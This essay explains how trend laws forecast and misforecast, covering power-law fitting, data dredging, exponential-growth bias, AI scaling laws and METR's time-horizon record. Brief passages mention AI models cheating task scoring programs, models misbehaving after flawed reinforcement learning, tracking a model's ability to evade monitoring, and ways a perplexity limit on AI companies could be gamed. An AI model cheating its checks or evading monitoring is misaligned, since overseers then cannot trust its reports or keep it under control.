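Finally, history may be the only evidence available. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished between an inside view, based on the details of a case, and an outside view, based on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman once belonged to a team that expected to finish a school textbook in about two years but took eight. While they were working on it, he asked a colleague how similar teams had fared, and the colleague recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years.

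A long historical curve can look like the best available outside view of an event without precedent, but an outside view depends on having good comparison cases. Forecasters can compare a textbook project with many earlier ones, but Hanson had only two or three past accelerations from which to forecast the next. Naudé has one industrial revolution, so he borrows comparisons from cancer and the evolution of life. He also uses the Doomsday Argument, which assumes that people alive today hold no special place among all the humans who will ever live. His estimates of the remaining life of industrial civilization range from under 400 years to 13,000.

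### How weak evidence passes for a power law

A power law can describe how one quantity changes with another, or how often different sizes occur. For example, there are many small cities and a few enormous ones. Researchers usually look for both kinds of power law by checking whether the data form a straight line on log-log axes.

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that a roughly straight line on a log-log graph is unreliable evidence of a power law. They drew 100 values from each of three known distributions, only one of which was a power law, and all three looked roughly straight. Fitting a line to a histogram, a common method, can also give the wrong exponent. For 10,000 values generated from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, it gave exponents between about 1.2 and 1.5.

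They proposed a stricter procedure. The researcher first estimates the exponent and the threshold above which the law is supposed to hold, then generates artificial data that follow the fitted law and checks whether the real data deviate from it much more than the artificial data do. Finally, the researcher compares the power law with rival curves.

Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that others had thought followed power laws. Seven failed, including the wealth of the richest Americans and the strength of Californian earthquakes. The other 17 were consistent with a power law, but the evidence was convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby-Dick*. For most of the rest, a log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fitted about as well. The choice of curve affects forecasts of how often the largest events will occur.

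Some critics have exaggerated these results. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Power Laws* disputes a claim in *Science* that the overwhelming majority of reported power laws had failed statistical tests. Seven of the 24 (29 percent) failed, and most of the others are unproven but not ruled out.

By one rule of thumb, a power law should form a straight line on a log-log plot over at least a hundredfold range on both axes. Few experience curves would meet this standard. If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, a hundredfold fall takes about 21 doublings, or a total of 1.6 million units. Wright had data on fewer than 150 aircraft, enough for a fivefold fall at most. It is hard to infer the cause of even a genuine power law, because many processes produce one, including adding up many quantities of which a few are very large.

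Naudé's paper shows how a careful method can lend authority to a weak result. He applied the first step of Clauset and colleagues' procedure to yearly world output, found that the power law began in 1700, and took this as the start of the industrial revolution. But the procedure assumes independent observations, such as the populations of different cities, and each year's output is mostly the previous year's output with a little added. In their tests, Clauset and colleagues also needed about 1,000 observations above the threshold where the power law begins to locate that threshold well, and the years from 1700 to 2024 provide only 325.

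The procedure's first step also returns an exponent for any series at all. The formula is

exponent = 1 + 1/(average of ln(x/m))

where x is each value and m is the threshold. Suppose an economy grows 200-fold at a perfectly steady rate. The average of the logarithms is then half of ln 200, or 2.65, and the formula gives an exponent of 1.38. Naudé's figure for world output is about 1.6. An exponent in this range is therefore what one would expect from ordinary growth, and it is no evidence of a special law.

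### Choosing the data after seeing them

Forecasters can also find a law by trying many formulas until one fits. If 20 useless formulas each have an independent 5 percent chance of fitting the data well by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The chance would be lower if the formulas closely resembled one another.

A forecaster can run many trials without noticing. Four possible data series, three start dates and two units of measurement make 24 combinations, which raises the chance of at least one lucky fit to 71 percent. Even if everyone is honest, when 20 forecasters each try one formula and only the successful one publishes, readers see a single impressive result.

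One remedy is to use a stricter test for each formula. If each of the 20 has only a 0.25 percent chance of passing by luck, the chance that any of them passes falls back to about 5 percent. The other is to test the winner on new data, where a useless formula again has only a 5 percent chance of passing.

Choosing the start date is an especially easy way to make a series fit a general law. *Machines of Loving Grace* uses the example of the fastest speed at which people have traveled. For thousands of years it was about 35 miles per hour, the speed of a horse. Steam trains matched this by 1830, and in 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour. A forecaster in 1969 who started the series in 1830 would have found a doubling time of about 15 years and expected people to travel at some 330,000 miles per hour by 2024. Instead, the Apollo record stood for more than half a century.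 The same book criticizes Kurzweil's computing chart for starting around 1900, which leaves out the abacus and other mechanical aids to calculation that improved slowly over thousands of years.

Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues made many such choices. They combined published population estimates, rejected those they judged grossly wrong, and smoothed the rest into a series of 206 points. Smoothing makes growth rates easier to compare, but it removes irregularities that might count against a formula. Their law has two formulas, each with a scale, an exponent and a singularity date. It also needs the year the first formula starts to apply and the year the second replaces it. The researchers chose all eight numbers after seeing the whole record.

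They checked the formulas against growth rates, which is a more sensitive test than checking totals. But the second formula has not yet been tested on new data. Because (t − 1919)^1.1 never stops rising, the formula implies almost 15 billion people in 2100, whereas the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10 billion around 2080. Growth rates have been falling for more than fifty years, but that alone is no reason to prefer the formula.

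Naudé's six steps raise a similar problem. The idea comes from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, who proposed in 1983 that if intelligent life requires k very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to t^k, so success is likely to come late. Among planets where all the steps happen in time, the last one falls in the final tenth of the available period 47 percent of the time if k is 6, but only 10 percent if k is 1. Carter chose six because he thought it best matched the fossil record. Naudé's steps toward the industrial revolution include a large population, accumulated knowledge and smaller families. Another historian could divide the same events into four steps or ten, which would change the 47 percent to 34 or 65.

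### Why exponential curves feel like discoveries

Most people underestimate exponential growth, which helps explain why a simple curve can seem revealing. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a 1977 psychology paper, gives the example of an index that rose from 3 in 1971 to 7, 20, 55 and then 148 in 1975. The index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so the best prediction for 1980 is 22,026.

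In an experiment published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found that people's guesses about exponential series followed an exponential curve, but typically with less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone who used exactly a fifth would expect the index to grow 22 percent a year instead of 172 percent, and to reach only about 400 in 1980. Showing people more of the series did not help, as Wagenaar and Timmers reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978).

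This early work is open to question. *On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) presents a classic experiment from that period, which scientists cited more and more often during the COVID-19 pandemic, as flawed. But newer experiments have found the same bias.

In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) tested 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, in March 2020. They described a country with 974 infections and asked how many there would be after 30 days. Half received a daily growth rate and the other half the equivalent doubling time.

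| Growth described as | True answer | Median guess | Share who guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 9% a day | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | About 13,000 | 15,000 | 41% |

Adding 26 percent of the original 974 every day, with no compounding, gives about 8,600 cases. The median guess of 15,000 was much closer to that than to the million that compounding gives. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it, since more than 80 percent of participants thought most of the others had guessed too low.

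The bias also affects judgments about the economy. Bet On It's *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?* quotes a study in the *Journal of Economic Psychology* in which participants estimated the total growth from 5 percent a year over 25 years. About nine in ten guessed below the correct answer, 238.64 percent.

Kurzweil appeals to this bias when he complains that people project the current pace forward. If he is right, their disbelief is weak evidence against an exponential forecast, but it isn't evidence for the forecast either. The researchers set a constant growth rate in their experiments, whereas many exponential trends outside the laboratory level off. A low guess about a real trend may therefore reflect a sensible expectation that growth will slow.

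A forecaster can also make the same trend seem more or less surprising by plotting its inverse. The 1977 paper set its rising index beside a falling one, which went from 22,026 in 1971 to 403 in 1975 and would reach 3 in 1980. The two are mirror images, but the paper notes that many readers will find 22,026 much harder to believe than 3. Kurzweil's chart shows how many calculations $1,000 will buy, a number that rises steeply. A chart of the cost of one calculation would contain the same information but look far less dramatic.

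### Laws as instruments of persuasion

Correcting people's intuitions about exponential growth can change their opinions. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, first asked Americans to estimate recent COVID-19 cases and found that they underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent. In a later experiment, the researchers told all participants that cases were doubling every three days. Some guessed the number of cases in 15 days directly, while others worked up to it in three-day steps. The second group's final estimates were 173 percent higher, and its members supported social distancing and a lockdown more.

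The participants who worked in steps better understood what the growth rate implied, so the technique persuaded them by legitimate means. It would be just as persuasive if the growth rate were about to change.

Trend-laws attract people who want to persuade others. Kurzweil's law has admirers among investors, and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson called Kurzweil's version of Moore's law "the most important thing ever graphed", according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Google and other technology companies funded Singularity University, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008, and Google hired him in 2012. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier describes such ideas as guiding principles for many influential technologists. A law that predicts rapid growth helps anyone raising money for a technology company, so it can spread whether or not it forecasts well.

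Precise dates also spread easily. Journalists were still writing about the theatrical date proposed in 1960 when the day arrived. People also look for meaning in precise dates. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues say their 1919 date might be an accident, but note that it coincides with the end of the First World War and with Edwin Armstrong's work on the feedback circuit, an ancestor of modern electronics. Their margin of error is five years either way, and any ten-year period in modern history contains events of that importance.

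A forecast's success or failure is harder to interpret once people act on it. If an industry adopts a forecast as a target, as chipmakers did with their roadmaps, the forecast may come true partly because of the effort it inspires. A warning can instead prove wrong because people act on it. In Schonger and Sele's example, 26 percent daily growth leads to a million infections. If the forecast frightens the country into measures that cut growth to 9 percent, there will be about 13,000 infections, and the forecast will have been 77 times too high. The 1960 doomsday paper is not a clear example of this, even if von Foerster meant it as a warning, because most of the parents who chose smaller families had probably never heard of it.

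Laws can also reassure people. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues draw what they call a positive conclusion, that the limits of the system in which AI develops should prevent a runaway explosion, just as limits prevented one in human population. Their analysis contains only population figures, so the conclusion depends entirely on the analogy. AI's growth depends on chips, electricity, money and research, and a formula fitted to births and deaths can't predict when any of those will run short.

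## Laws that tie AI performance to compute

Scaling laws relate an AI model's error to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power, or compute, used to train it. They contain no dates, so their forecasts, like those from Wright's law, are conditional. They predict the error to expect from a given amount of compute.

Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers measure its errors by the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 10 percent chance would have a loss of about 2.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would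 be 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

### The power laws of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one input (parameters, data or compute) was limited, the loss L fell as a power law in that input. In the formulas below, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, C is the compute, and a, b and c are fitted constants.

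| Scarce input | Formula | Fall in loss per doubling | Fall in loss per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | L = (a/N)^0.076 | 5% | 16% |
| Data | L = (b/D)^0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Compute, spent in the best way | L = (c/C)^0.050 | 3% | 11% |

Halving the loss through compute alone would take about a million times as much of it.

Kaplan and colleagues could change one input while holding the others fixed, which researchers who fit laws to historical records cannot do. This let them avoid the problem that makes Wright's law hard to tell from Moore's. The compute trend also held over about a hundred-million-fold range of compute. But the loss given by the formula falls only about 2.5-fold across that range, so other curves could fit nearly as well.

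Kaplan and colleagues also recommended how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and four more to learn from. With fixed compute, a larger model must therefore train on fewer tokens. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They found that the best model size grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the data as only C^0.27, so a lab with ten times the compute should build a model about five times larger and roughly double its data.

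"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) acknowledged that its formulas would eventually fail. Language is partly unpredictable, so the loss can't fall to zero. The paper's formulas for data and compute also contradicted each other when extended to a loss of about 1.7, at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of compute (a petaflop-day is about 8.6 × 10^19 operations). The paper predicted that the laws would break down at or before that point. Its estimate of the point was accurate only to within a factor of ten.

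### What Chinchilla changed

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models at the AI company DeepMind. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) recommended instead that model size and data grow equally, each as C^0.5.

| With 100 times the compute | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 29 times larger | 10 times larger |
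| Training data | 3.5 times more | 10 times more |

They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. According to *EfficientLLM* (2025), Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and also beat a model with 530 billion parameters. Companies had been building models too large for their data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chinchilla had 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3 had only one or two.

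The formula changed too. The new version was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from too little training. The floor, E, matters a great deal for long forecasts. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0. The pure power law of 2020 forecasts 1.42 after a thousandfold increase in compute, but if the floor is 1.7, the loss will never reach 1.7.

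The 2020 curves fitted very well, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of deviation at the largest scales they tried. One source of error was that they left the parameters that store the vocabulary out of their count of model size, because this gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". Those parameters make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. Later researchers attributed much of the disagreement over the exponents to this choice and to the small size of the models.

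Hoffmann and colleagues made a similar mistake. They estimated the best split in three ways, the third by fitting the formula above. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published constants from the third method were inconsistent with the results of the other two and did not fit the data in the original paper's charts. It also notes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls as data quality improves. So the exponents are specific to a particular kind of model, training method and data set. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model.

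Scaling laws can forecast very well within one training method. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. This tested the forecast out of sample, over a far wider range than for any cost curve, although companies are more likely to publish successes than failures.

### Progress that pretraining loss misses

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures from GPT-3.5 onward in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The loss, measured on the company's own unpublished code, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the loss then barely changed until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. It has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3.

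OpenAI's models improved greatly in those three years, mostly through the stages after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This produced reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal index of general capability in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026).

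| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored far higher. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also improved at nearly the same loss, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

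Reasoning models also improve with a third kind of compute, the amount they use while answering. Accuracy on many tasks rises as they think for longer, according to the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning works mainly by making models think longer. If so, its gains are expensive, because a company pays for training once but for thinking every time someone asks a question. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) contrasts this with data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the cost of a given score on a hard mathematics test fell quickly after a model first reached it. Both can be true, because the newest abilities may stay expensive even as those from a year earlier become cheap.

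A forecaster in 2023 who equated AI progress with lower pretraining loss would have been wrong even with a perfect scaling law, because labs had found other ways to use compute that the law did not cover.

### From lower loss to useful ability

There is also a gap between a model's loss and what the model can do, even when only pretraining changes. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions produced it.

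For example, suppose a mathematical proof is 1,000 tokens long, but only 10 of them are decisions where a wrong choice ruins the proof. A model that makes each decision correctly half the time completes the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If it improves to 90 percent on each decision, it succeeds about 35 percent of the time, but its average loss over the 1,000 tokens falls by only 0.006. Guessing punctuation slightly better could lower the loss by the same amount without improving the proofs.

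Pachocki reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he guessed that more transformative abilities would appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, reflect useful ability better than the loss does, but still imperfectly. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that led its capability index, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

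### The dispute over perplexity as a limit

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that AI companies adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for limits with safeguards before each step up. Perplexity has some appeal as a basis for such limits because, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, it has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks became obsolete.

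Kaplan replied on 4 December that the loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he gave three reasons why it is a poor basis for a limit. First, it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, companies could game it by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to recent incidents of its models misbehaving. Kaplan proposed also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

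Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming such a limit. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity is then infinite, because −ln(0) is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so crude but might struggle with subtler changes. They also warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods under a limit, and a company that later broke it could use them all at once. They still support the proposal as a first step if a reasonable third party enforces it.

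The numbers are hard to compare across companies because each company measures loss on its own code. Pachocki acknowledged this, and Kaplan says only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test. Ord suspects that even the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly due to how it was measured, and OpenAI concedes that its test set is small.

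The gaming objection has mattered little for forecasting so far, because companies kept these figures private and had no reason to distort them. An official limit would give them a reason to do so, making the record less useful to forecasters.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Predicting AI performance from a scaling law requires a forecast of compute. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Better algorithms had also been cutting the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, which has much the same effect as buying more chips. Epoch AI separates the two trends by comparing models of equal capability and estimating how much less compute the newer ones needed.

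According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include the cost of answering users' questions, so they do not show how quickly training runs are growing.

Money will limit this growth before long. Four more years at Anthropic's rate would take its spending from about $40 billion a year to about $10 trillion, a third of current US output. Moore used the same kind of calculation in 1995 to argue that the chip industry's growth had to slow. Such a calculation puts an upper bound on how long the trend can last but doesn't predict when it will slow.

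Epoch AI reports that demand for chips continues to exceed supply. In 2024, it estimated that electric power and chip manufacturing would be the tightest constraints on training runs up to 2030, but it still judged a run with about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 to be feasible by then. That analysis predates the growth of reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which now compete with pretraining for chips.

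When labs run out of training text depends on the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues corrected. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, or about 214 times Chinchilla's training data, although the true figure could be three times higher or lower. If data grow as C^0.5, a lab would use all of this text once compute reached 46,000 times Chinchilla's, which would take about seven years at 4.5-fold a year, or until 2029. Under the 2020 exponent, the same increase in compute would require only 18 times Chinchilla's data, so text would seem plentiful. Labs can also train on private, artificial or non-text data, so 2029 is not a firm limit.

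### The falling price of a given score

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Over three years, they tracked the lowest price of reaching set scores on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. A version of OpenAI's o3 released in January 2025 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

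The rate of decline varies with the task. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score chosen.

The rate at which prices fall also depends on how long ago a model first reached a given score. Prices fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. Applying the average rate of 13-fold a year to an older ability would therefore be too optimistic. A task that costs $1 today would cost about 0.6 cents in two years at the average rate, but about 4.5 cents at 4.7-fold a year.

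These are prices, so they also reflect profit margins and any losses that investors are covering. One reader of the article suggested that including AI companies' losses would flatten the curve. Another pointed out that businesses also pay for retries and human checking, which are probably getting cheaper much more slowly. The 13-fold figure is a trend over time, unlike a scaling law, and it does not separate the effects of cheaper chips, better algorithms and competition.

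### Turning a scaling law into a dated forecast

To predict when a model will reach a given loss, a forecaster has to combine the scaling law with a forecast of compute. The table uses the 2020 exponent of 0.05 and ignores the floor and any improvement in algorithms.

| Growth in compute | Compute after five years | Loss after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold a year | 1,800 times as much | 31% lower |
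| Doubling every year | 32 times as much | 16% lower |
| None | Unchanged | Unchanged |

All three answers come from the same law. Algorithmic progress adds more uncertainty, since efficiency that tripled every year would grow 243-fold over five years.

Compute is fairly predictable over a year or two, because companies order chips and build data centers well in advance. It is harder to predict how they will divide it among pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering questions. The loss of OpenAI's models stayed almost flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 largely because the company found better uses for its compute than more pretraining. A few companies make that choice, and by December 2026 two of them were publicly discussing whether to limit pretraining by agreement.

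## The AI time-horizon trend and its forecasting record

Forecasters can avoid guessing how AI companies will use their compute by plotting what finished models can do against their release dates. The best-known chart of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long skilled people take to do them. Like Moore's law, the trend uses the date as its only input. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project called the chart "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

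### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest more than a working day. Each task comes with full instructions and a program that scores the answer.

Professionals with about five years of experience on average then attempt the tasks. METR paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours, according to the blog emptysqua.re. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. Statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically had about four human attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead.

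Next, METR gives the same tasks to an AI model, with six separate runs per task, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the last step, which fits a curve to the results. The formula is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, and α and β are constants for that model. This is a logistic curve, but it describes how success falls with task length and implies no ceiling on progress over time. Each doubling of length cuts the odds of success by the same percentage. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

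According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), METR first reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. These imply a β of about 0.57, meaning that each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43 percent. At that rate, it would have succeeded on a nine-hour task about a quarter of the time.

A model's "time horizon" is based on how long tasks take people, though many readers take it to mean how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model also does not have a 50% chance of success on every task at its horizon. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from newcomers, whom METR compares to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who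 already knew the project would need less time.

### A faster trend since 2024

METR published its first results in March 2025, based on 170 tasks. The 50% horizon had grown from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doubling roughly every seven months. Extending that trend put the horizon at one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and expanded the set to 228, including 31 that last eight hours or more, up from 14 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR remeasured 14 of its 33 models and compared the doubling times.

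| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old figures for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in the later years. But changing the tasks also made growth over that period look faster, because it lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

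The new task set could reliably measure the best models for only a few months. In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, then lowered the figure to about 12 after correcting a mistake in its fitting method. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models solved so many of the tasks that METR could hardly rank them. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, the last model in the series, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

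*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published METR's replacement on 20 November, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

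### Forecasts and outcomes

During 2025 the seven-month trend looked slightly too slow. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found four successive models one to three months ahead of it. The gap widened to 13 months in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. A line that starts at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and doubles every seven months reaches 12 hours in March 2027. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers published soon afterward, still used the seven-month trend for its projections.

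Other forecasters expected much faster growth. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments for a burst of progress in 2025 from scaled-up reinforcement learning. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, included a superexponential line for the 80% horizon, and a reply to tdo compared that line with GPT-5's result. *AGI Progress Journal* fitted an accelerating curve in early 2026.

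On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but Cotra raised the figure because recent growth looked faster. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a horizon of over 100 hours was more likely (Cotra, 2026). Around the end of 2025, ten to twelve METR staff had also answered an informal poll about the same date.

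The table counts a work week as 40 hours.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month line, March 2025 | About 8 hours in November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | Roughly 1 hour |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Possibly 8 hours by August 2025 | 2.3 hours (3.6 on the new tasks) |
| METR staff poll, about the end of 2025 | 68% chance of over 16 hours by the end of 2026, 29% chance of over 32 | About 40 hours in November |
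| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026, probably 15 to 40 | About 40 hours in November |
| *AGI Progress Journal*, early 2026 | Over 60 hours in July 2026 | About 40 hours in November |
| *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, early 2026 | A week in 2028 | A week in November 2026 |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November |

The outcome for *AI 2027* is an estimate based on the 394-minute 50% horizon of GPT-5.2, the last leading model of 2025, and on the assumption that the ratio between the two horizons was the same as for GPT-5.

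Forecasts based on the long-run trend were too low, and those that assumed a sharp acceleration were too high. In January 2026, METR's figures included three growth rates. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025, the trend since 2019 gives about 19 hours a year later, the trend since 2023 gives 36, and the trend since 2024 gives 90. The trend since 2023 came closest, but nothing in the January data distinguished it from the other two.

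Cotra's January forecast is closer to the November figure than the March revision. That could still change, because newer models have come out since GPT-6 Astra and one more doubling would bring the record to 80 hours. The revision rested partly on the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end equals the estimate for Opus 4.5, which would mean no progress between the two models. Cotra knew this and also cited other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

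*AGI Progress Journal* relied more heavily on the same data point, calculating a doubling time of 49 days from GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 alone. It used the 14.5-hour figure for Opus 4.6, which METR soon corrected.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI tracks a second trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Like METR, Epoch uses a statistical method from standardized testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate. The index has no external unit such as hours of work, so its points measure only relative ability.

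In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which was above the trend and beat GPT-6 Astra's record of 169. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take more than four months. Within about a week Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2, so the high score is less likely to be a fluke in one company's results. Two high scores in one month still can't show whether the rate of improvement has changed.

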